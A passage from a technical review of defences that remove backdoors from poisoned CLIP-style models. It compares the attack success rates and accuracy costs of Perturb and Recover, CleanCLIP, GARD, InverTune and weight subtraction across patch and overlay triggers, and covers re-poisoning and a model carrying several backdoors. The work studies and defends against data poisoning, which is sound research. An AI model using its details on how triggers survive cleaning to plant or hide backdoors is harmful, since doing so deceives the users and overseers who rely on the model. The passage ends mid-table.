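Perturb and Recover calls this variation marginal. That is true of the accuracies, but a standard deviation of six points in ASR is large for a defender who gets a single run and cannot measure the ASR. Even so, the 20-point gap to CleanCLIP on the striped patch is probably too large to be due to chance.

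Most of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, so Singh and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on a million pairs, of which 0.05% carried the noise overlay. Perturb and Recover lowered its ASR from 91.3% to 0.0%, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 5.9% to 6.1%. Such a weak model gives little evidence of how much accuracy the method sacrifices, and the method also removed this trigger in other experiments. Singh and colleagues did not test the two-loss models on which CleanCLIP did so badly in Verma and colleagues' search.

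### Patches are harder to remove than overlays

With the same τ, cleaning removed the striped overlay backdoor from both encoders, but the striped patch still worked on 40% to 50% of images. BadCLIP's trigger, also a patch, still worked too. The noise patch was much less effective after cleaning, so a small area alone does not make a trigger resistant to cleaning.

The distortions may explain part of the difference. Singh and colleagues present the method as having no bias towards particular triggers, in contrast to CleanCLIP. But they varied the distortions on the striped-overlay model, and the noise turned out to matter:

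| Distortions | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CutOut only | 52.4% | 18.7% |
| Gaussian noise only | 50.9% | 0.2% |
| CutOut and uniform noise | 50.7% | 1.0% |
| CutOut and Gaussian noise (default) | 53.5% | 0.1% |

The contrastive loss pulls a noisy image towards its true caption, which trains the encoder to ignore faint patterns spread over the picture. That should help more against overlays than against a patch of strong colours. Singh and colleagues don't report a run without distortions, so it is unclear how much the push away from the poisoned model achieves by itself.

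A newer method gives more evidence that the two kinds of trigger need different treatment. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) searched for image changes that moved a poisoned ViT-B/32 model's embeddings as far as possible, without using the trigger or the target. It compared faint changes to the whole image with a freely chosen patch in the centre. On a model poisoned with BadCLIP, whose trigger is a patch, the best patch raised the average probability of the target label by 3.43 points, while the best whole-image change raised it by 0.11. On a model attacked with BadVision, which spreads a faint pattern over the image, the whole-image change raised it by 30.61 points and the patch raised it by 0.03.

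GARD uses both kinds of change for cleaning. It recomputes them throughout fine-tuning and trains the encoder to give the changed image the same embedding as the original. This reduces the encoder's sensitivity to small changes, which triggers exploit, whereas Perturb and Recover moves the embeddings of ordinary images and relies on that to break the backdoor. Wang and colleagues report an ASR below 1% for all six attacks they tested on both encoders, with competitive accuracy. In their tests, Perturb and Recover, run with 500,000 trusted pairs, failed on at least one attack, as did every other method they compared.

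### Raising τ on ViT-B/32

Singh and colleagues write that a defender can reduce the ASR significantly by changing τ, and they support this with a short sweep on ViT-B/32. The results are again clean accuracy and ASR, in percent:

| τ | Average cosine at the threshold | Striped patch | Triangle overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | −0.075 | 54.4 / 50.1 | 54.9 / 15.6 |
| 2.25 | −0.125 | 53.4 / 44.2 | 54.4 / 14.7 |
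| 2.3 | −0.15 | 52.3 / 40.6 | 53.8 / 12.1 |

"Significantly" is too strong. Raising τ from 2.15 to 2.3 lowered the striped-patch model's accuracy by 2.1 points and its ASR by 9.5 points, or 4.5 points of ASR for each point of accuracy. For the triangles, ASR fell by about 3 points for each point of accuracy. Going from the poisoned model to τ = 2.15 had removed about 9 points of ASR per point of accuracy with the striped patch. ASR fell at every step, but by no more than the variation between repeated ResNet-50 runs.

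The cosines show that the sweep covers a narrow range, so larger values of τ might still remove the backdoor, as they did on ResNet-50. On this evidence, raising τ a little on a ViT-B/32 model will slightly reduce accuracy and may or may not weaken the backdoor.

### How much the schedule contributes

Singh and colleagues conclude that the learning-rate schedule has little effect on the result. Their evidence is the earlier comparison of the two losses under CleanCLIP's schedule. Adding the results with their own schedule, which peaks at 0.00003 instead of 0.00002, completes it:

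| Loss | Schedule | Striped patch | Striped overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | CleanCLIP's | 53.0 / 62.3 | 53.1 / 61.8 |
| Perturb and Recover | CleanCLIP's | 53.1 / 51.5 | 55.1 / 25.4 |
| Perturb and Recover | Its own | 53.0 / 42.4 | 53.5 / 0.1 |

The overlay results contradict that conclusion. Switching to CleanCLIP's schedule raised the ASR from 0.1% to 25.4%, while repeated runs with the original schedule had varied by only 0.1 points. Accuracy also rose by 1.6 points, so the gentler schedule seems mainly to have traded backdoor removal for accuracy. The nine-point difference for the patch could be due to chance.

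The total improvement over CleanCLIP was 62 points of ASR for the overlay and 20 for the patch. The schedule change accounts for about 40% of the overlay improvement and 46% of the patch improvement, and the rest appeared when the loss changed. The lead over CleanCLIP in the main results therefore comes partly from a schedule designed for the new loss. Nobody has reported the reverse test, which would combine CleanCLIP's loss with the Perturb and Recover schedule.

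Two runs with the same threshold τ can end with an ASR of 0.1% or 25.4%, depending on the learning rate schedule, so a defender cannot determine the outcome by setting τ alone.

### ViT-L/14: a lower ASR and a lower accuracy

On ViT-L/14, the largest version they cleaned, Singh and colleagues kept τ at 2.15. They used batches about half as large and halved the number of epochs, which kept the number of updates similar:

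| | Striped patch | Watermark text |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 73.5 / 100.0 | 73.7 / 99.3 |
| CleanCLIP | 68.7 / 84.5 | 68.9 / 83.4 |
| Perturb and Recover | 65.8 / 0.0 | 65.2 / 17.0 |

On ViT-L/14, Perturb and Recover completely removed the backdoor for the striped patch, the most stubborn trigger on the two smaller models. But it lowered accuracy by about eight points, roughly three more than CleanCLIP did, and a stronger CleanCLIP run might also have removed more of the backdoor. On the ResNet-50 model, raising CleanCLIP's learning rate had lowered the striped patch's ASR by 45.5 points and accuracy by 3.2 points. A similar drop in ASR on ViT-L/14 would still have left it at nearly 40%, so Perturb and Recover probably has the better trade-off there, but by a smaller margin than the table suggests.

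The same threshold thus lowered accuracy more in the larger model than in the ResNet-50 model, which lost 4.6 points with the striped patch. A defender who copies τ from one version of CLIP to another should measure the accuracy again, because the loss may differ.

### With fewer trusted pairs

A defender may not have 250,000 trusted pairs. Singh and colleagues repeated two ResNet-50 runs with less data:

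| Trusted pairs | Striped patch | Striped overlay |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 48.4 / 76.8 | 48.4 / 13.4 |
| 100,000 | 48.8 / 56.0 | 48.1 / 0.5 |
| 250,000 | 53.0 / 42.4 | 53.5 / 0.1 |

Using less data worsened both backdoor removal and zero-shot accuracy, so the whole trade-off curve shifted. Part of the damage may come from the shorter run. If the number of epochs stayed at ten, 50,000 pairs gave only about 240 updates, which left the model much less time to recover after being pushed away from the poisoned one. More epochs might have helped, but Perturb and Recover reports no such run.

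### Planting the backdoor again

An attacker who knows the method might try to exploit the way it rewards distance from the poisoned model. After the defender cleans a model, the attacker poisons it again, and the defender cleans it a second time. The original poisoned model is now far from the one being cleaned and still matches ordinary images with captions well. Returning to it would satisfy both parts of the loss and restore the original backdoor.

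Singh and colleagues tested this with the striped overlay:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 58.6% | 98.6% |
| Cleaned | 53.5% | 0.1% |
| Poisoned again | 53.7% | 98.0% |
| Cleaned again | 48.2% | 0.1% |

The model did not return to its earlier state. However, the test used a trigger that the method removes easily, and a striped patch might have behaved differently. Each cleaning also lowered accuracy by more than five points, and the second loss added to the first. A defender who repeats the treatment as a precaution should expect to lose accuracy again.

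### Cleaning a model that has no backdoor

A defender who does not know whether a model is poisoned may clean one that has no backdoor, which lowers its accuracy and gives the owner only some reassurance. When Singh and colleagues ran Perturb and Recover on OpenAI's original ResNet-50 model, its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 54.3%, a relative loss of 9%.

The poisoned ResNet-50 models lost 3.3 to 5.2 points of accuracy and ended between 52.9% and 54.4%. The healthy model started higher, probably because nobody had fine-tuned it on Conceptual Captions to plant a backdoor, and it ended in the same range. The owner therefore cannot tell from the drop in accuracy whether the model had a backdoor.

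Singh and colleagues note that the owner can control this drop in accuracy by adjusting τ, but the benefit may be limited. Xun and colleagues' poisoned ResNet-50 models ended at a similar accuracy, roughly 54.6%, after fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone, although the settings differed. Much of the drop may come from fine-tuning on a narrow set of captions. If so, a lower τ would weaken the cleaning and recover little accuracy.

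## Classification and retrieval scores of the same cleaned models

Nearly all the results so far come from zero-shot classification on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues also tested their cleaned models on retrieval with COCO, and the two tests often lead to different conclusions. One model with an ASR of 16% on ImageNet still returned the attacker's target for 91.5% of triggered COCO photographs. In another case, two cleaning methods tied on ImageNet accuracy but differed by six points on COCO.

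### How the COCO test works

The main clean score is top-5 text retrieval, the share of 5,000 photographs for which a correct caption appears in the first five results. The ASR is the share of triggered photographs for which a caption about the target appears in the first five.

This ASR depends on the pool of captions. Singh and colleagues could not compute it for the target "strawberry" because no caption in their pool mentions strawberries. A pool with captions about bananas should also contain photographs of bananas, and even a model without a backdoor should return banana captions for those. This probably explains why their lowest COCO ASR is 1.4%, while several of their ImageNet ASRs are 0.0%.

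For some models they also report top-1 retrieval, which counts only the first result, both from photograph to caption (text retrieval) and from caption to photograph (image retrieval). The ResNet-50 model poisoned with the striped patch scores 73.1% on top-5 text retrieval, 48.0% on top-1 text retrieval and 33.1% on top-1 image retrieval, so a one-point loss is proportionally larger on the measures with lower scores.

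### Accuracy lost on each test

The CleanCLIP runs on the striped patch, compared earlier by learning rate, lowered COCO accuracy less than ImageNet accuracy:

| Cleaning run | ImageNet points lost | COCO accuracy | COCO points lost | COCO ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | 73.1% | – | 99.9% |
| Rate 0.00001 | 2.1 | 71.6% | 1.5 | 85.6% |
| Rate 0.00002 | 4.6 | 69.7% | 3.4 | 52.1% |
| Rate 0.00003 | 7.8 | 67.2% | 5.9 | 18.2% |
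| Rate 0.00002, batches of 512 | 3.0 | 70.8% | 2.3 | 71.3% |
| Rate 0.00002, ten epochs | 7.9 | 67.8% | 5.3 | 31.4% |

In every run, COCO accuracy fell by about 70% to 80% as many points as ImageNet accuracy did. The difference was larger relative to the original scores. At the highest rate, the model lost 14% of its ImageNet accuracy and 8% of its COCO accuracy.

The trusted pairs are a likely reason. They are captioned web images, so fine-tuning on them trains the model on something close to the COCO task. Results from the poisoning step, which also used fine-tuning on such pairs, support this explanation. The seven ResNet-50 copies that Singh and colleagues themselves poisoned scored about two points lower than OpenAI's original on ImageNet, but almost the same on COCO, where the original scores 72.8%.

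Perturb and Recover can reverse this pattern. With the striped patch on ViT-B/32, cleaning at the default distance threshold τ of 2.15 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 points and COCO accuracy by 3.0. Raising τ to 2.3 lowered them by another 2.1 and 4.5 points. With the triangle overlay, the same increase lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.1 points and COCO accuracy by 2.6. A defender who checks only ImageNet accuracy when raising τ would therefore miss the larger loss on COCO.

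The gap was wider still on SigLIP, a relative of CLIP whose training loss judges each image-caption combination separately. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent:

| | Striped patch, ImageNet | Striped patch, COCO | Watermark text, ImageNet | Watermark text, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 74.8 / 99.8 | 85.0 / 97.8 | 74.7 / 99.4 | 85.1 / 99.5 |
| CleanCLIP | 70.2 / 56.8 | 80.4 / 61.8 | 68.4 / 87.6 | 79.9 / 90.1 |
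| Perturb and Recover | 70.1 / 36.6 | 74.4 / 60.1 | 69.3 / 30.9 | 72.7 / 60.4 |

Against the striped patch, Perturb and Recover does better than CleanCLIP on ImageNet, with the same accuracy and an ASR 20 points lower. On COCO, its accuracy is six points lower and its ASR is almost the same, so CleanCLIP is the better choice for retrieval. Singh and colleagues write that Perturb and Recover keeps higher clean accuracy on SigLIP, but that is true only for the watermark trigger on ImageNet.

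They set τ to 3.4 for SigLIP because its loss has a different scale, and they did not search for a better value. By the formula in the previous section, this threshold corresponds to pushing the average cosine down to −0.7, much further than the −0.075 used for CLIP. The large drop on COCO is consistent with what happened when τ was raised on ViT-B/32, but testing one value of τ is not enough to confirm that the high threshold caused it.

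### Cleaning with synthetic pairs

The choice of trusted pairs can also move the two scores in opposite directions. Singh and colleagues cleaned ViT-B/32 models with pairs from SynthCLIP, a public collection whose pictures come from an image generator. They kept τ and the other training settings the same:

| Trigger | Trusted pairs | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | None (poisoned model) | 59.8 / 99.1 | 72.5 / 98.9 |
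| | 250,000 real | 54.4 / 50.1 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| | 250,000 synthetic | 50.0 / 15.9 | 71.0 / 22.6 |
| | 500,000 synthetic | 48.0 / 3.7 | 69.4 / 8.8 |
| Watermark text | None (poisoned model) | 59.3 / 99.8 | 71.8 / 99.8 |
| | 250,000 real | 56.1 / 37.3 | 70.2 / 45.4 |
| | 250,000 synthetic | 49.5 / 5.9 | 70.2 / 15.1 |
| | 500,000 synthetic | 49.3 / 5.2 | 70.2 / 11.0 |

With the striped patch, switching from real to synthetic pairs cut the ASR by more than 30 points on both tests. ImageNet accuracy fell by 4.4 points, but COCO accuracy rose by 1.5. The synthetic pairs were therefore better on both measures for finding captions, while someone classifying photographs would have to weigh the lower ASR against the loss of accuracy.

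Singh and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy fell because generated pictures differ from the real ones in CLIP's original training data, and that COCO accuracy held up because SynthCLIP's captions are better. They tested neither explanation. Pairing real photographs with newly written captions would separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures.

### Backdoors that survive on only one test

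The ASR depends on the test as well. The cells below give the ASR on ImageNet and then on COCO after cleaning:

| Trigger | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, Perturb and Recover | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, Perturb and Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 14.5 / 19.4 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 6.4 / 11.2 | 0.1 / 1.4 |
| Striped patch | 62.3 / 52.1 | 42.4 / 20.9 | 86.8 / 84.7 | 50.1 / 51.6 |
| Noise overlay | 19.5 / 44.3 | 0.0 / 1.6 | 0.1 / 2.9 | 0.0 / 1.5 |
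| Striped overlay | 61.8 / 76.0 | 0.1 / 5.0 | 15.2 / 22.4 | 0.1 / 1.7 |
| Triangle overlay | 48.7 / 71.6 | 10.3 / 24.1 | 91.4 / 98.5 | 15.9 / 91.5 |
| Watermark text | 42.4 / 32.5 | 18.1 / 11.4 | 62.9 / 55.4 | 37.3 / 45.4 |
| WaNet | 0.0 / 5.1 | 0.0 / 2.3 | – | – |
| BadCLIP | 40.1 / 62.6 | 30.4 / 31.2 | 19.6 / 28.5 | 18.2 / 27.1 |

Neither test is consistently stricter. On ResNet-50, the striped patch worked less often on COCO than on ImageNet, while the triangles worked more often.

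The largest gap between ImageNet and COCO ASR was for the triangles on ViT-B/32 after Perturb and Recover. At three values of τ, the ASR stayed between 12% and 16% on ImageNet and between 89% and 94% on COCO, so the gap was not an accident of one run. The triangles also had a higher ASR on COCO than on ImageNet after every other cleaning run, including RoCLIP on ResNet-50, which left 37.1% on ImageNet and 84.6% on COCO.

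The top-5 rule probably contributes. In retrieval, the attack succeeds if a caption about bananas appears anywhere in the first five results, whereas on ImageNet it fails if "banana" comes second. A weakened backdoor can therefore still count as a full success in retrieval.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the correct caption came first for only 2.1% of the triggered photographs, compared with 43.4% of the ordinary ones. If the banana captions had only reached second or fifth place, the correct caption would often still have come first. The triangles therefore still overrode most of what the pictures showed. On ImageNet, most triggered images must receive either their correct label or a wrong label other than "banana", but Singh and colleagues do not report which. Perhaps some of ImageNet's 1,000 labels fit the altered embeddings better than "banana" does, while the COCO pool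 has no such alternative.

The opposite happened with the striped patch on ViT-L/14. Before cleaning, the backdoor worked on all ImageNet images but only 22.6% of COCO photographs. After CleanCLIP, it still worked on 84.5% of ImageNet images but only 6.3% of COCO photographs. Someone who tested only retrieval could have concluded that CleanCLIP had almost removed the backdoor. The top-5 rule cannot explain this gap, because it should have raised the COCO figure. The model is not generally resistant in retrieval either, since the watermark text had an ASR of 97.7% on COCO before cleaning.

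Wang and colleagues also found gaps of similar size when they cleaned poisoned ViT-B/32 models with Perturb and Recover at a lower learning rate and tested them on ImageNet and on a retrieval dataset they do not name. For a BadCLIP backdoor with the target "mushroom", the ASR after cleaning was 19.6% on ImageNet and 99.3% in retrieval. For a plain yellow patch, it was 41.2% on ImageNet and 0.8% in retrieval, although that backdoor had worked on only 53.4% of retrieval images before cleaning. When they used CleanCLIP instead, the ASR for the yellow patch was 31.5% on ImageNet and 1.3% in retrieval.

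### Does the model recognise triggered images again?

A cleaned model with a low ASR may still fail to match triggered photographs with their own captions. Someone could then add the trigger to a photograph to keep it out of search results.

Accuracy on triggered images measures this directly. The next table gives top-1 text retrieval for the ResNet-50 models, first on triggered photographs and then on ordinary ones:

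| Trigger | Poisoned model | CleanCLIP | Perturb and Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 1.1 / 47.9 | 32.5 / 44.3 | 37.4 / 44.4 |
| Striped patch | 0.3 / 48.0 | 14.8 / 43.8 | 21.8 / 44.7 |
| Noise overlay | 0.5 / 47.7 | 18.4 / 44.3 | 39.6 / 44.9 |
| Striped overlay | 0.9 / 46.9 | 8.6 / 44.5 | 27.9 / 44.0 |
| WaNet | 0.0 / 46.9 | 23.1 / 43.2 | 24.7 / 45.3 |
| BadCLIP | 0.4 / 48.1 | 16.3 / 44.7 | 23.2 / 45.3 |

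With the striped patch, Perturb and Recover restored about half of the model's ordinary accuracy and CleanCLIP about a third. Both methods reduced WaNet's ImageNet ASR to 0.0%, but the cleaned models found the right caption for triggered photographs only a little more than half as often as for ordinary ones.

Part of this shortfall may be unrelated to the backdoor, because a warp or a patch makes a picture harder for any model to recognise. Singh and colleagues do not report how well a never-poisoned model recognises the triggered photographs, so the remaining effect of the backdoor is unknown. The comparison between methods is safer because both were tested on the same triggers. After Perturb and Recover, the models recognised more triggered photographs than after the other method for all six triggers, though only slightly more for WaNet.

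Embedding distances also show that a model can have a low ASR without having fully recovered. For the noise overlay, Bansal and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.57 between images and their triggered copies after CleanCLIP, which left an ASR of about 10%. Fine-tuning with ImageNet labels reduced the ASR to zero but left a larger distance of 0.71. Training on labels may spread embeddings apart in general, so this comparison is only suggestive.

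Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single method, GARD. The ASR ended below 1% for both BadCLIP and BadVision, but the average cosine similarity between an image and its triggered copy was 0.993 for BadCLIP, an almost complete recovery, and 0.817 for BadVision.

### What to measure besides ImageNet

A defender cannot measure accuracy on triggered images without the trigger, but can measure clean accuracy on any task. The most useful test is the task the model will be used for, because two cleaned models can score similarly on one measure and differently on a closely related one. With the striped overlay on ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP and Perturb and Recover scored within half a point of each other on ImageNet and 1.2 points apart on top-5 text retrieval. On top-1 text retrieval, CleanCLIP scored 45.9% and Perturb and Recover 39.9%.

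The better method also depends on the direction of the search. Averaged over the six ResNet-50 models in the last table, Perturb and Recover scored 0.6 points higher than CleanCLIP at finding a caption for a photograph, but CleanCLIP scored 1.1 points higher at finding a photograph for a caption. An owner who runs an image search should test how well the model finds photographs from captions.

The test data should also differ from the data used for cleaning. Wang and colleagues got their ImageNet results from models cleaned on ImageNet photographs with captions such as "a photo of a dog", which closely resemble the test. They ran the retrieval test on separate copies cleaned with 20,000 ordinary captioned images, so GARD's high ImageNet accuracy doesn't show how well the same models would retrieve captions.

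Other uses need their own tests. Singh and colleagues argue that these backdoors would not simply carry over to large vision-language models, which use only CLIP's image encoder, because the attack needs the text encoder. They did not test this, and a result from Bansal and colleagues casts doubt on it. A classifier they trained without captions on a poisoned image encoder still gave most triggered images the target label. An owner who plans to use only the image encoder should therefore not assume that the backdoor is harmless.

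Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues report the accuracy of cleaned models on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which contain newly collected photographs, artistic renditions and sketches of ImageNet classes. Bansal and colleagues list CLIP's accuracy on these datasets among the reasons to use such models. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of captions could plausibly reduce these scores more than the ordinary ImageNet score, and a defender can check this without knowing anything about the backdoor.

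## Repairing only the part that carries the backdoor: InverTune and weight subtraction

CleanCLIP and Perturb and Recover retrain the whole model on ordinary images and captions, which can damage any of its abilities. InverTune and weight subtraction instead reconstruct a trigger and then change the model mainly where that trigger has an effect. In their developers' tests, they brought the ASR of most backdoors below about 1%, usually with less damage than the whole-model methods in the same tests. They still lowered accuracy by up to seven points, and a wrong guess about the target label left much of the backdoor in place.

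### Finding the target label and a stand-in trigger

InverTune, which Sun and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026, first computes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible. In a poisoned model, the easiest way to a wrong answer often runs through the backdoor, so many of the errors land on the target label. The method therefore suspects the label whose frequency rises most:

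$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\,\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

P_clean(y) is the share of ordinary images that the model labels y, and P_adv(y) is the share after the perturbation. The search covers the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Sun and colleagues planted six backdoors with the target "mushroom" in OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP. One of them, BadEncoder, attacks only the image encoder and here uses a white square as its trigger.

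| Attack | Rise for "mushroom" | Largest rise for another label |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 39.9 points | Echidna, 23.3 points |
| Blended | 61.1 points | Doormat, 4.8 points |
| SIG | 37.4 points | Agaric, 17.6 points |
| WaNet | 26.4 points | Agaric, 26.0 points |
| BadEncoder | 4.2 points | Pillow, 0.6 points |
| BadCLIP | 97.2 points | Agaric, 2.1 points |

The right label came first every time. The margin was thinnest for WaNet, but an agaric is itself a kind of mushroom.

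The second step reconstructs a trigger for the suspected label. It consists of a pattern t and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel of an image x:

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot t + (1-m)\odot x$$

An optimiser adjusts both to minimise a weighted sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inver}} = 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$$

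The first loss is low when the model matches the altered image with the target's caption and not with the captions of other classes. The second keeps the altered image's embedding close to the original's, the third keeps the two images looking similar, and the fourth keeps the mask small. The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to look like the attacker's, as long as it has the same effect. On the six poisoned models, the reconstructed triggers produced the target label for 76% to 91% of images, compared with 80% to 98% for the real ones.

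Sun and colleagues say the method is not very sensitive to the four weights, but their results include exceptions. For SIG, the wave pattern, raising the weight of the mask loss from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the stand-in's success rate from 76% to 12%. A defender could notice this failure because measuring the stand-in's success rate does not require the real trigger.

### Tuning only the neurons that react

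InverTune then runs ordinary images and copies with the stand-in trigger through the model, and compares the average activations in each layer:

$$d = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{triggered}}\rVert}{\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

InverTune selects the layers where d exceeds the average by more than one standard deviation. In the ResNet-50 model attacked with BadCLIP, d was 1.38 in the last of the four main stages and no more than 0.18 in the other three. The backdoor's effect was much less concentrated in the ViT-B/32 transformer, where two of the twelve blocks met this threshold with values of only 0.38 and 0.36, against an average of 0.25.

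Within the selected layers, a clustering algorithm divides the neurons into two groups by how strongly they react to the stand-in. InverTune updates only the more reactive group, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tune}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{activation}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}$$

The activation loss makes these neurons respond to a triggered image as they do to the same image without the trigger. The preservation loss keeps the similarities between ordinary images and captions at their values in the poisoned model. Perturb and Recover, by contrast, pushes the embeddings of ordinary images away from those the poisoned model gives them. InverTune can keep the old similarities because the activation loss acts on the backdoor directly.

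The method uses 50,000 ImageNet images in total, but the final tuning uses only one batch of 64 images and 200 updates. The procedure takes about two hours on one consumer graphics card, and half of that time is spent reconstructing the trigger.

### What InverTune removed, and at what price

Sun and colleagues compared InverTune with fine-tuning on the contrastive loss alone, CleanCLIP, CleanerCLIP and Perturb and Recover. The next table averages their results over the six attacks. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in percent. Their COCO scores are top-10, so they are not comparable with the top-5 scores in the previous section.

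| Method | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 57.55 / 90.22 | 71.00 / 98.35 |
| Contrastive loss only | 54.64 / 52.91 | 69.00 / 59.12 |
| CleanCLIP | 52.61 / 33.18 | 65.75 / 45.19 |
| CleanerCLIP | 52.04 / 9.57 | 66.13 / 14.34 |
| Perturb and Recover | 53.13 / 8.95 | 67.43 / 12.58 |
| InverTune | 54.96 / 0.34 | 69.47 / 0.76 |

InverTune has the highest accuracy and the lowest ASR on each test. Against BadCLIP, it lowered the ASR from 98.36% to 0.49% and accuracy from 58.32% to 55.25%. Perturb and Recover, the next best at removing that backdoor, left an ASR of 17.78% and an accuracy of 50.95%.

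The average understates the usual accuracy loss on ImageNet because the BadEncoder model, which started at only 53.10%, gained almost three points during the repair. In the other five models, InverTune lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average. Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone lowered it by a similar 4.1 points but removed far less of the backdoor.

Accuracy fell more on transformers. With BadCLIP, it dropped by 6.1 points on ViT-B/32 and by 7.0 points on ViT-B/16, from 66.78% to 59.80%, while the ASR ended below 0.2% on both. Perhaps a repair aimed at a few layers does more damage when the backdoor is spread over many, as the layer measurements suggest, but Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

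### β as the new strength setting

The weight β sets how firmly the tuning holds on to the old similarities, so a lower β means a stronger repair. Sun and colleagues varied it on the ResNet-50 model with BadCLIP:

| β | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 58.32% | 98.36% |
| 1.75 | 57.00% | 10.65% |
| 1.5 | 56.64% | 8.98% |
| 1.25 | 56.51% | 6.14% |
| 1 | 56.38% | 5.86% |
| 0.75 | 55.72% | 1.56% |
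| 0.5 (default) | 55.25% | 0.49% |
| 0.25 | 54.29% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.004% |

As β fell, each point of ASR removed came with a larger loss of accuracy. The gentlest setting removed about 66 points of ASR for each point of accuracy lost. Going from there to the default removed about 6 points of ASR per point of accuracy, and halving β again removed the last half-point of ASR but lowered accuracy by a whole point. At β = 0, nothing preserved the match between images and captions, and the model became useless.

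A poor choice of β between 0.25 and 1.75, however, does little harm. Varying β sevenfold across that range changed accuracy by 2.7 points and the ASR by about 11, whereas tripling CleanCLIP's learning rate changed the ASR by 72 points with the striped patch. The triggers differ, but a defender who has to guess would much rather guess β than CleanCLIP's learning rate.

However, the researchers could check their default of 0.5 against the true ASR. They report this sweep for only one attack and one encoder, so the safe range may be narrower for other attacks or encoders.

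### A wrong target, several targets or none

To measure what a mistake in the first step would cost, Sun and colleagues ran the rest of InverTune on the BadCLIP model with the wrong label:

| Label used for the repair | Rank in the first step | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (correct) | 1 | 55.25% | 0.49% |
| Agaric | 2 | 55.70% | 0.97% |
| Maillot (a swimsuit) | 3 | 55.99% | 49.38% |
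| Cardigan | 5 | 56.19% | 57.56% |
| Bee | Chosen at random | 56.48% | 78.88% |

Guessing a near-synonym of the target label removed the backdoor almost as well as guessing the label itself, but an unrelated label left at least half of it in place. Accuracy rose as the guess got worse, so a defender who compared these repairs by accuracy would choose the one based on the worst guess, "bee".

The attacker may also pick a target that is not among the 1,000 labels. Sun and colleagues argue that a related ImageNet class would then work instead, as "agaric" did for "mushroom". This is plausible for common objects but less so for a person's name or a brand. All the targets they tested were ImageNet classes, so the argument rests on one pair of closely related labels. In the preprint, they also list as a limitation that they used only one technique to generate the perturbations.

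InverTune also failed to find the target of a very weak backdoor, which used about 50 poisoned pairs among 500,000 and worked on only 1.3% of images. With about 250 poisoned pairs, the backdoor worked on 65.53% of images, and InverTune reduced this to 0.05%.

A model can also carry several backdoors. With four of them, one round of InverTune left three with ASRs between 20% and 24%. A second round brought all four below 2.5%, and accuracy ended at 54.81%, 3.6 points below the poisoned model's. Sun and colleagues do not give a rule for deciding whether another round is necessary when the true ASR is unknown.

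Tuning the model directly on the universal perturbation, without reconstructing the trigger, gave an average ASR of 53.21% and accuracy about 1.6 points lower than the full method. A pattern that exploits the same weakness is evidently a poor substitute for one optimised to behave like the trigger. The reconstruction does not have to be perfect, though. Against an attack designed to resist reconstruction, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 63.51% of images, yet the repair still lowered the real trigger's ASR to 0.01%.

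InverTune's clearest advantage may be that it does little damage to models without a backdoor. When Sun and colleagues ran it on such a model, a ResNet-50 CLIP, the first step pointed to "wool" in one run and "desktop computer" in another, and the stand-in triggers worked on less than 0.2% of images. The repair lowered accuracy from 59.69% to 59.13% in one run and 59.02% in the other. Perturb and Recover had lowered the accuracy of the same version of CLIP by 5.3 points.

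### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, take a different approach, which doesn't single out layers or neurons. They first train the poisoned model a little further on triggered images paired with captions about the target, which strengthens the backdoor. The resulting change in the weights shows the direction in which the backdoor lies, and they then move the original model the opposite way:

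$$\hat{\tau} = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b, \qquad\qquad \hat{\theta} = \theta_b - \alpha\,\hat{\tau}$$

θ_b are the weights of the poisoned model, and θ_{b+t} are its weights after the extra training. If that training raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.52 and α = 2, the method subtracts twice the change from the original weight, so the repaired weight is 0.46.

The scaling coefficient α controls the strength of the subtraction. At zero the model is unchanged, and larger values remove more of the backdoor but also move the model further from its original weights. Once the defender has computed the direction, trying another α takes only a subtraction and a new accuracy test, so a full sweep takes much less compute than with CleanCLIP, where every new learning rate requires another training run.

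Subtraction can spare ordinary accuracy only if the weight change that affects triggered images hardly affects other images. Abdelraheem and colleagues call this property weight disentanglement, and they tested it on ViT-B/32 models they had turned into classifiers and poisoned. They split the total weight change into a backdoor part and a remainder, and found that over a wide range of scales, the backdoor part mostly affected only triggered images and the remainder mostly only the others.

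They then poisoned complete CLIP models with 1,500 triggered pairs among 500,000. To estimate the direction, they used either the real trigger or one from DECREE, an existing detection tool that searches for a small pattern that makes the embeddings of different images alike. The label that the poisoned model gave to images with this pattern served as the suspected target. Each cell again gives accuracy and then ASR, in percent:

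| Model and trigger | Poisoned | CleanCLIP | Subtraction, real trigger | Subtraction, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
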